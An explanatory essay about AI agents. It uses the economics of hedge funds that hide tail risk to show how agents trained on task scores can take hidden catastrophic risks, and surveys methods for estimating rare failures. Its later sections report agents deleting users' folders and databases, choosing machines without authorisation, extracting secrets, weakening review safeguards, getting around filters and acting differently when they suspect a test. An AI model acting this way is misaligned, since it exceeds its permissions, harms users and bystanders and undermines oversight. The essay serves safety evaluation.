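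Foster and Young consider a case where bonds pay 5% and a skilled manager beats them by 10% a year for ten years. An unskilled imitator, whom they call a mimic, has a 38.6% chance of matching that record for all ten years. On a $100 million fund with two-and-twenty fees, they put the mimic's expected fees at more than $40 million. The skilled manager gets more than $80 million because that fund actually grows.

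The investors do much worse. On the same assumptions, they have about $104 million on average after ten years with the mimic, compared with $163 million if they had bought the bonds themselves. That average is misleading, because they have about $269 million if the fund survives and nothing in the 61% of cases where it fails.

A mimic too cautious to accept those odds on one fund can open several that look separate and make independent bets, so that the total fees come out close to the average. Until a fund crashes, its record is identical to the skilled manager's, so it should attract new money just as quickly.

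### Four repairs that fail

Foster and Young then test four popular ways to change managers' pay.

Many contracts already contain a high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund rises above its previous peak. A mimic still collects bonuses under this rule, because the fund sets a new peak every year until it collapses. High-water marks can also hurt clients of honest funds. CAIA, a professional body for alternative investments, gives the example of a manager who loses 20% of a client's $100 and closes the fund rather than work for no bonus. The client moves the remaining $80 to a new fund, which gains 25% and charges a $4 performance fee. The client ends up with $96, but would have had $100 if the old fund had stayed open and made the same gain, because it would have charged no performance fee on that recovery.

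Another proposal is to hold back the 20% bonus until the end of the ten years. If the mimic's fund survives that long, it will have grown to $352 million and the bonus will be about $43 million. The fund survives in only 38.6% of cases, so the expected bonus is about $17 million, not the $43 million that Foster and Young give. Their conclusion still holds, because the mimic can also expect about $24 million in management fees along the way, for a total of about $41 million, close to what the mimic would have made with yearly bonuses. A patient mimic loses little by waiting, because the faked growth raises the final bonus by about enough to offset the risk of a crash.

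Requiring managers to keep their own money in the fund doesn't necessarily deter a mimic. A manager could secretly cancel the exposure by taking the opposite position elsewhere. Even if the contract forbids this, the stake loses nothing on average compared with bonds. Measured against bonds, a $10 million stake has a 38.6% chance of growing to 2.59 times as much and a 61.4% chance of being lost entirely, which averages out to $10 million. A mimic who cares only about averages will accept those odds and collect fees on everyone else's money.

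That leaves fines for bad results, which Foster and Young consider the best of the four in theory. To make sure that a manager can pay, the contract has to require a deposit in advance. Suppose the deposit is $10 million and the manager gets a single fee at the end of the ten years. Ignoring interest again, the mimic loses the deposit 61.4% of the time, an average loss of $6.1 million. The mimic collects the fee the other 38.6% of the time, so the job is worth taking only if the fee is above $15.9 million. A skilled manager never pays the fine, but could have turned the $10 million into $25.9 million by investing it privately, and so also wants a fee above $15.9 million. The two thresholds are the same for any deposit and any record, so any fine that deters mimics also deters skilled managers.

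In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, the published version of the argument, Foster and Young (2010) conclude that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled from unskilled managers. Clawbacks, which take back bonuses after later losses, don't fix this unless investors can also see what the manager is doing. Foster and Young acknowledge that some performance measures cannot be gamed. The difference is probably that a score can fall without limit when a fund is wiped out, while a manager can lose only what they have.

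### Contracts that change the payday

*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models investors who learn about a manager's skill from the fund's returns and move their money accordingly. The manager can secretly make trades that earn nothing on average but change what investors believe. Her best strategy is to sell disaster insurance and add some noise to the premiums so that investors can't tell where the money comes from. Earlier models often gave the manager only a few kinds of risk to choose from, but here she chooses tail risk even though she could pick bets with any pattern of gains and losses.

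Managers are most tempted to take hidden tail risk when they are impatient, could invest much more money if they had it, and have strategies that earn a lot for the risk involved. "Fallen stars", who looked promising and then disappointed, are especially likely to gamble. In this model, a high-water mark deters gambling as long as investors leave their money where it is, but it generally fails once money follows performance, because a good record then brings in a larger fund to charge fees on.

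Makarov and Plantin propose a contract that delays the manager's pay for a period that depends on her cumulative performance. A longer delay makes it more likely that a hidden risk causes a loss before she is paid. Someone who fakes 10% a year has a 38.6% chance of lasting ten years and a 15% chance of lasting twenty. The promised payment also changes over time so that it is always worth at least as much to the manager as what she could get elsewhere, which leaves her no reason to renegotiate. Makarov and Plantin offer a theoretical basis for the many proposals after the 2008 crisis to combine delayed bonuses with clawbacks in bankers' pay, and they add that the delay should vary.

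This is consistent with Foster and Young's result because the goals are different. Foster and Young want a contract that no unskilled person would sign, and their mimic is willing to wait. Makarov and Plantin are trying to stop a manager whose skill is still uncertain from gambling, and they can use her future career to persuade her. Their solution would probably be demanding for real investors, who would have to commit to a long contract and keep adjusting it.

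### How common is it?

Return data can show how badly a fund does in a crash, but not whether the manager was hiding the risk. The best studies therefore measure the fund's exposure to crashes and don't draw conclusions about the manager's motive.

Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, examined 6,252 hedge funds between 1994 and 2009. They sorted the funds by how much value each lost when the risk of extreme falls in the stock market increased. The most exposed fifth earned about 6% a year more than the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other common risks. This is roughly what we would expect if part of the industry's returns came from selling disaster insurance.

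Among 603 funds that survived 1998 and were still open in mid-2007, a fund that did 10 percentage points worse than another in the 1998 crisis did about 5.6 points worse in 2007–2008. This suggests that the losses came more from a lasting way of doing business than from bad luck, although the 1998 results explain only 8.8% of the differences in performance between funds in the later crisis. The comparison also leaves out every fund that collapsed between the two crises, so it may miss the worst cases.

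The most exposed funds tended to be young, to have high-water marks and to have managers with none of their own money in the fund. It makes sense that they were young, because new funds have the most to gain from a good record. *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers*, a study of 2,998 funds, finds that strong returns attract new money to funds of all kinds, especially newer ones. The result about managers' own money is harder to reconcile with Foster and Young, whose mimic doesn't mind having a stake. Real managers are probably more afraid of losing their savings than the mimic is, so a stake may discourage some gambling even though it can't screen out every unskilled manager. Another possible explanation is that careful people are more willing to invest in their own funds.

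In *Tail risk in hedge funds*, Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017) found a similar premium of 4.68% a year among funds that invest mainly in shares. Tail risk was higher where the manager's fees gave a stronger incentive. It was also higher after poor performance, which fits the prediction about fallen stars. Agarwal and colleagues linked more borrowing to higher tail risk, while Jiang and Kelly found that the most exposed funds tended not to borrow.

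Some evidence points the other way. Agarwal and colleagues found that by October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, hedge funds that invest in shares were carrying less tail risk than if they had kept their earlier holdings. The funds had sold some of their most crash-prone shares and bought put options for protection. The paper also mentions a rival theory that successful funds profit from other investors' fear of disasters while bearing little of the risk themselves.

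An extra 5% or 6% a year might also be a fair price for a risk investors knew about. Lo thinks most sophisticated investors can spot a fund that simply sells puts. Earlier evidence suggests that many funds' returns resemble those of a put seller, but Foster and Young say this doesn't prove anyone is doing it on purpose.

Fund collapses are more vivid evidence, though they can't show how common the practice is. *How to lose money in derivatives*, by Lleo and Ziemba, discusses Long-Term Capital Management, Amaranth and Victor Niederhoffer's fund, and argues that managers are pushed into reckless bets because they earn large fees on gains and face small penalties for losses. Banks have had the problem too. In a 2008 report quoted by Makarov and Plantin, the Swiss bank UBS told its shareholders that its pay system hadn't properly distinguished skill from returns that depended on cheap funding.

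Taking tail risk is common among hedge funds and profitable, at least between crashes. It is still unclear how much of that risk managers deliberately hide.

### From fund managers to AI agents

The fast method on the shared server is like a fund that sells puts, in that it usually does well but can occasionally cause a large loss. It has a 90.9% chance of getting through 953 tasks without a deletion, the same as the mimic's chance of surviving a year. In both cases, we should expect a good record whether or not there is a risk of disaster.

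Neither a fund manager nor an agent needs to intend to deceive anyone to build a good record on hidden tail risk. Foster and Young point out that investors fare the same under a con artist as under an honest trader on a lucky streak, and the agent is closer to the lucky trader. In Makarov and Plantin's model, by contrast, the manager adds noise to her returns to hide the risk she takes. Training on the clean-up score gives an agent no reason to hide its risks unless doing so earns a higher score.

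The theorem doesn't apply to agents, though. A mimic can copy any record because it can trade bets of every size at roughly fair prices in financial markets. Those prices also limit the harm, since investors lose nothing on average before fees. An agent has no such market, so it can pass on tail risk only if its task contains a suitable shortcut, and nothing then keeps other people's losses in proportion to the agent's gain. The fast method's losses to other people are about four times its gain, a much worse ratio than in any contract the mimic sells.

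Pay also works differently from training. A manager wants money and can read a contract to see who will bear a loss, whereas training can steer an agent into a loophole that nobody has noticed. A crash ends the manager's income, while the agent goes on to the next task, so a disaster hurts the agent's record less than it would hurt the manager's.

Career concerns can also make managers either more or less careful about tail risk. Di Maggio (2015), in *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps*, models managers who could protect their investors from a crash but sometimes choose not to. Protection costs money and makes a fund look mediocre until a crash comes. If investors will then flee every fund, the careful manager gets no credit for the protection. An agent that does one clean-up at a time has no reputation to protect, but the company that sells it does. If one agent's disaster would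 turn customers against all such agents, a company that had paid for extra safety might not get much credit either.

Perhaps the most useful difference between a fund manager and a trained agent is that the manager can turn down the contract. Fines fail in Foster and Young's model because skilled managers have better uses for their money. A trained agent has no savings and no other job to go to, so this is no reason to expect penalties to fail in training, provided the agent encounters enough disasters there to learn from them. But the company that would have to add the penalty is much more like the fund manager. It collects the revenue, its owners have limited liability, and it can refuse any deal that would make it pay for all the damage.

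## Why do ordinary tests miss rare catastrophes?

Mostly because they are too short. If each test has probability p of ending in disaster and the tests don't affect each other, a single test passes without one with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row do so with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

On the shared server, the fast method deletes another team's data once in 10,000 tasks, so there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 tests will show no deletion. But 1,000 tests of each method will nearly always show that the fast one succeeds more often, because its lead of five percentage points is more than four times the standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance).

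### The rule of three

When the failure rate p is small, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np reaches about 3. This is the basis of the "rule of three": after n tests with no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Tests without a deletion | Chance of this with the fast method | Deletion rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
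|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | above 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 90% | above 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 37% | above 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 5% | above 1 in 10,000 |

The 95% confidence level means that a method with a deletion rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher would complete 30,000 tests without a deletion at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the method is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how plausible a high deletion rate was before the tests.

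Even 30,000 clean tests wouldn't justify using the fast method. It beats the careful one on the full average only if it deletes data less than about once in 40,000 tasks, and showing that takes 120,000 clean tests. A version that deleted data once in 100,000 tasks would meet that threshold, but it would have a 70% chance of at least one deletion in 120,000 tests. After one deletion in n tests, the upper limit on the deletion rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 190,000 tests in all.

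In their survey of agent evaluation, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) estimate that useful confidence intervals on rare failures require 10,000 or more episodes, far more than standard benchmarks include.

### Why the estimated average is unstable

Evaluators who count the outside loss in full face the same problem as an agent that trains on too few tasks. After 1,000 tests of the fast method, about nine in ten evaluators would see no deletion and estimate its full average at near 0.95. Most of the others would see one deletion and estimate it at near −1.05. The true average is 0.750, and no evaluation of this size can produce an estimate close to it.

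The loss per task has a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with about 0.2 for the recorded score. The number of tests needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so estimating the full average takes about 8,000 times as many tests as estimating the recorded average. An evaluator would need about 70,000 tests for the gap between the two methods' full averages to reach twice the standard error.

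Hoeffding's inequality, a standard guarantee on the accuracy of an average, requires a number of tests that grows with the square of the largest possible loss. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. To get the guarantee, the company would need 10¹⁶ times as many one-mile test trips as it would if a crash were no worse than an ordinary bad trip. This is a worst-case figure, and a tester who knew more about the losses could manage with fewer trips.

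### Running each task several times

Some benchmarks run every task k times and can then report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once, or pass^k, the share that it completes every time. As Liu and Li put it, the two measures distinguish occasional from sustained success. This distinction is useful for judging an agent that will do the same job every day.

However, pass^k would make the fast method look even better. If every clean-up is equally difficult, the fast method's pass^8 is 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the careful method's is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the fast method's lead grows from 5 points to 23. Deletions lower its pass^8 by only about 0.05 points because pass^k, like the recorded score, counts a deletion as one more failed run.

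Repeated runs may not find many more deletions either. If deletions depend on luck during the run, eight runs of the same 1,000 tasks have a 55% chance of producing at least one. But if they depend on the folder, perhaps because its owner is missing from the records, the extra runs add little because they use the same 1,000 folders, and the chance stays near 10%.

Some evaluations take the severity of failures into account. Liu and Li describe one that separates small numerical errors from breaches of critical limits, and a method that can reject an agent for the severity of its worst failures even if it meets the usual performance targets. But a severe failure can only count against an agent if it occurs during the evaluation.

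### Searching for failures

Random testing wastes most tests on easy cases. Suppose every deletion on the server involves a folder whose owner has left the company, and 1% of tasks include such a folder. The fast method then deletes data in 1 in 100 of the tasks with such a folder, and 300 tests on those tasks without a deletion would rule out that rate. But it is hard to know in advance which tasks to test.

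In 2018, Uesato and colleagues proposed using an agent's failures earlier in training to predict which starting conditions would make the finished agent fail. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide much data on its failures, but earlier versions fail more often. During training, the researchers recorded each starting condition, such as the shape of a race track or the pose of a simulated humanoid, along with the agent's stage of training and whether it failed. They then trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure. To find a failure, they drew thousands of random starting conditions, ran the finished agent only on the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed.

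This kind of search finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. To estimate the rate, the researchers used importance sampling, which tests dangerous conditions more often and gives each failure less weight to compensate. If f(x) is the network's predicted probability of failure from starting condition x, they accepted a randomly drawn x with probability √f(x) and gave any resulting failure a weight proportional to 1/√f(x). The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as f(x) is never zero for a condition that can cause failure.

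| Median or typical number of episodes | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| First failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of 3, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Failure rate to within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. Using the predictor led to a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability didn't improve steadily during training, so choosing the last version would have been a poor rule.

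The method assumes that early and late versions fail in related ways. If the predictor underrates a dangerous type of starting condition, a limited number of tests will often underestimate the failure rate. On the server, early versions of an agent might delete folders because they misread dates, while the finished version might delete them only when the ownership records are wrong. Testers who relied on the predictor would then check the wrong folders. The experiments also ran in simulators, where crashes hurt nobody, and a similar search for the server agent would need a copy of the server.

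### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without a failure can still show how close the agent came to one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this closeness to forecast language models' behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe if a tester asks once, but it still has a 0.001 chance of giving a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

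They first measure this probability, p, for every query in the evaluation, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words or by asking many times. They then convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line:

log(share of queries with a higher score) = aψ + b

Setting the share to 1/n gives the expected score of the worst of n queries, −(log n + b)/a. This forecast rises with n because the slope a is negative. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

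Here is an invented example in which the score rises by 1 each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Worst query in | Score | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1 | 7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 69% |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once could easily see no harmful answers, even though a deployment of 100,000 queries would probably include a query that usually gets a harmful answer.

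Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also found that a large deployment can be very likely to produce a harmful answer even if no single query is, because small probabilities add up.

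These results depend on ten data points and on the assumption that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source. The largest deployments in the experiments were only about a thousand times the size of the evaluation. For the server, a tester would need a similar measure of near misses, such as how often the agent would delete a given folder if it faced the same decision again. Measuring that for a long task would probably require running much of the task many times.

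### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the straight-line forecast can be badly wrong on real prompts. They took user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast for the riskiest prompts was too low. This may be because the true scores follow a curve or because the evaluation lacks some rare type of prompt. If a model's behaviour on common prompts is unrelated to its behaviour on rare ones, no way of fitting the line will correct the forecast.

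Their solution is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. At each training step, they split a large set of tasks into a small "evaluation" set and a large "deployment" set, make the forecast from the first, compare it with the highest scores in the second, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This could make a model easier to predict by making it worse, so their main method blocks the part of any adjustment that would raise a task's risk score. When they left out this safeguard in one experiment, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of the failure they were tracking rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

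In that experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. With the safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 sets that the model hadn't trained on.

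The result is promising for models of up to 8 billion parameters. But the training data had to include the rare attacks, so the method helps with small evaluations of a danger that developers can already produce many examples of. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked longer replies for such leaks and found none. Other researchers have a different aim and use extreme value theory during training to reduce the losses themselves.

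### Estimating the risk from inside the model

All the methods so far need failures or near misses. The Alignment Research Center argues that some failures will be too rare for any search to find, and that researchers should try to estimate their probability from the model's internal workings. In its example, an AI system takes a catastrophic action only if 20 internal features are active at once. If the features are independent and each is active 1% of the time, researchers can calculate the probability as (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, without observing the catastrophe.

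Multiplying the rates of two errors gives the rate at which they occur together only if the errors are independent. Suppose the server agent deletes another team's folder only when it mistakes the owner and also overlooks recent edits, and each error happens in 1 task in 100. A few thousand tests could measure both rates, and multiplying them gives a deletion rate of 1 in 10,000. But if a single missing record causes both errors, the true deletion rate could be as high as 1 in 100.

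Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating how often very small language models produce rare outputs. They chose outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion random inputs, and measured the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

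Some methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that would trigger the output. The main alternative recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and split each record into a part that pushed towards the rare output and a remainder. It then paired every first part with every remainder, turning 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the output. Both approaches beat random testing, but importance sampling gave the best estimates. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, also says its approach has not yet surpassed importance sampling.

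Wu and Hilton still see a case for examining a model's internal workings. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse, searching for an input that produces a particular code would fail. But the probability of that code would be easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the recombination step because its two parts are not truly independent. The new method starts with a set of internal records, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. Nine rounds that each kept one record in ten would reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models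 and nearly tied with it on the third. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because its estimates tend to be too high, which may be the preferable error when the rare event is a catastrophe.

These experiments covered models with at most four layers and outputs of a single token (a word or part of a word). Deleting a folder takes a series of decisions and depends on files outside the model, so the methods are far from usable on the server.

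### Replaying past traffic

Another approach is to make the tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a method OpenAI uses before releasing a model. The developers take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, remove the older model's last reply and everything after it, and have the new model reply instead. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and automated graders then count each known kind. After release, the developers run the same graders on real traffic to check how accurate the forecast was.

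OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases in the GPT-5 series. The median forecast of a behaviour's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 the forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

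The assumption that nothing will change is also hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate did for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better overall. It did better on the large changes, which matter most, and was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers can reduce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a median error of 1.2 for a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic. This error measures only how realistic the simulation is, because it involves no forecast about a new model. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its system too much.

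Realistic tests are also harder for a model to recognise, which makes it harder for the model to behave better than usual during them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests. It classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, and at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations.

For coding agents, which can damage real systems, another model imitated the response to each command. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past responses to similar commands and read-only network services. When it had all of these, a separate model did no better than chance at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones.

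Replay could work well on the shared server, where a million replayed clean-ups should turn up about 100 deletions if the graders can recognise them. But OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is also importance sampling.

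### What no sample contains

More tests don't help with conditions that are missing from the data. If the company introduces folders with two owners after the evaluation, 30,000 clean tests on single-owner folders don't show how the agent will handle them. Williams and colleagues point out that people may use a model with new abilities in new ways, so old conversations may not trigger its new failures. Checking that the test data resemble real traffic isn't enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

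Tests also miss losses that nobody records. If the server's monitoring catches only half of all deletions, 30,000 tests without a recorded deletion rule out only rates above 1 in 5,000. If the other team discovers its losses months later, the monitoring may catch none, in which case no number of clean tests can rule out any deletion rate. Importance sampling and extrapolation don't help, because both need somebody to define the failure first.

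An automated audit can sometimes find a failure that nobody had defined. Williams and colleagues show that theirs would have found calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1. But that behaviour was fairly common and could be seen in the model's own records. The record of a folder being deleted from the server might look exactly like that of a successful clean-up to anyone who didn't know whose folder it was.

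## Do current AI agents risk other people's data to finish tasks?

Current AI agents sometimes risk other people's data to finish tasks, but rarely in ordinary use, and in the best-documented cases the person who lost the data was the one who had asked for the work. In developers' tests and several incidents in July 2026, agents took destructive actions, meaning they deleted, overwrote or disabled something of value without authority. It is harder to establish that the higher score for finishing a task causes this behavior, because mistakes and overly broad permissions can do the same damage.

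### Overwriting a user's work

One of OpenAI's tests closely resembles the situation on the shared server. The testers put a user's changes and data where a careless coding agent is likely to overwrite them, then give the agent a difficult task. OpenAI published the results for GPT-5.6 in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The GPT-5.6 family, from July 2026, consists of the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna.

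| Model | Left the user's data alone | Left it alone and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Both models had a combined score of 0.44 because Sol completed a slightly larger share of the tasks on which it did no damage (53%, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5). Like the recorded score on the shared server, the combined score counts an overwritten file the same as a harmless failure, so anyone using it to choose between the two models would have seen no difference.

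The scores are harder to compare because OpenAI changed its prompting. It had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting. For GPT-5.6, it tried to train that caution into the models instead, while also making them better at working on their own. If GPT-5.5 had the extra instructions when it scored 0.88, some of the drop may come from removing them. The test harmed nobody, and because the testers planted the data to cause trouble, the 17% can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary work.

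### Everyday coding tasks

OpenAI estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary work by replaying past coding sessions with a new model. An automated monitor reads the result, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Most of what it finds is minor, such as overstating confidence. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or turning off a monitoring system. Level 4 is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor has never correctly assigned it outside artificial tests.

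By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), labelled 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's account. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

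OpenAI doesn't identify whose work it was. If it belonged to the user, the user bore the loss from the agent's guess. If it belonged to a colleague, the case looks a lot like the one involving the shared server.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was flagged less often than its predecessor, Sol, on 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). The difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Flags at levels 1 and 2 also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

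These figures are not rates of data loss. OpenAI describes four of Astra's level 3 cases, and none involves deleting anything. In one, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the agent extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it weakened a safeguard that stopped people from releasing unreviewed code. The simulated actions harmed nobody, but in real use they would probably have put colleagues and customers at risk as well as the user.

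In 9.6% of these sessions, Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This check can't catch a suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

A separate test placed the models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI gave both models the default user policy, which tells an agent when to stop and ask for approval, the rate was 0.0% for both. A rounded zero is reassuring about common failures, but the fast method on the shared server, which deletes another team's data in 0.01% of tasks, would also round to 0.0%.

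### Reckless actions by Claude models

Anthropic has found similar behaviour in its Claude models. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the company calls an agent reckless when it ignores explicit or common-sense safety constraints. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a case study of destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of users' goals. The case study covers one test on an artificial system and another that reruns parts of sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

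*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* highlights a case in which someone asked the model to stop one evaluation task and it stopped others too. Unless the other tasks belonged to the same person, the loss fell on people who had not asked the agent to do anything. Anthropic says its worst examples came from earlier versions of the model.

Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Researchers found signs in the model's internal activity that it was aware of overstepping at the time.

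Such behaviour seems to be rare in daily use. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and a few to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses) and were aimed at finishing the user's task. Anthropic reports the same rate and aim for out-of-bounds behaviour by Mythos 5.1. Because the Opus 5 monitoring covered Anthropic's own use, the company and its staff would presumably have suffered most of any damage.

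The two companies' rates can't be compared directly, so they don't show that Claude is several times safer than Astra. A long coding task can contain many completions, so the same agent could have one bad task in 1,600 and one bad completion in 10,000. The companies also count different things, and Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 covers attempts to get around restrictions rather than lost data. Even at a rate just under 0.01%, there would be nearly 100 of these attempts a day on a service that handled a million completions daily.

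### Deleted files and databases

In 2025, an AI assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database, one that supports a live product, despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case in the introduction to their study of agent reliability. Losing such a database first harms its owner, and can also harm everyone who uses the product.

Several developers reported similar losses with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The best documented case is *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database. Matt Shumer, an AI investor, was using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in a mode that gave it a lot of independence. During a clean-up task, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) misread $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's folder, and ran a command to delete that folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the process, but most of the files were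 already gone.

Joey Kudish's agent finished its task correctly, then started a clean-up he hadn't requested. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the agent gave a subagent a wrong or incomplete location, and that the subagent began deleting files from his home folder. Kudish had backups, so he mainly lost time.

Bruno Lemos lost more. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes his complaint that Sol "just deleted my entire production database". *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Sol had decided, unprompted, to run "destructive integration tests", which check how a program's parts work together and can erase data. Lemos bore the immediate loss, but any customers with data in the database could have suffered too.

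Willison (2026) quotes an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex. The deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access to their computers without a sandbox (an isolated space that limits what the agent's commands can reach) and without a second model to review its actions. The agent tried to point $HOME at a temporary folder but deleted the real home folder instead, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake". OpenAI had looked into only a handful of reports, and it called such deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

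This explanation fits what happened to Shumer and perhaps to Kudish. It doesn't fit Lemos's case if Vaughan is right about the tests.

We can't calculate a failure rate from the reports because they leave out the clean-ups that went well. They probably also underreport losses to other people. Users quickly notice when their own home folder disappears, and they know which agent was running. Another team on a shared server might take months to notice a missing folder, and even then might not suspect an agent it had never used.

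### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

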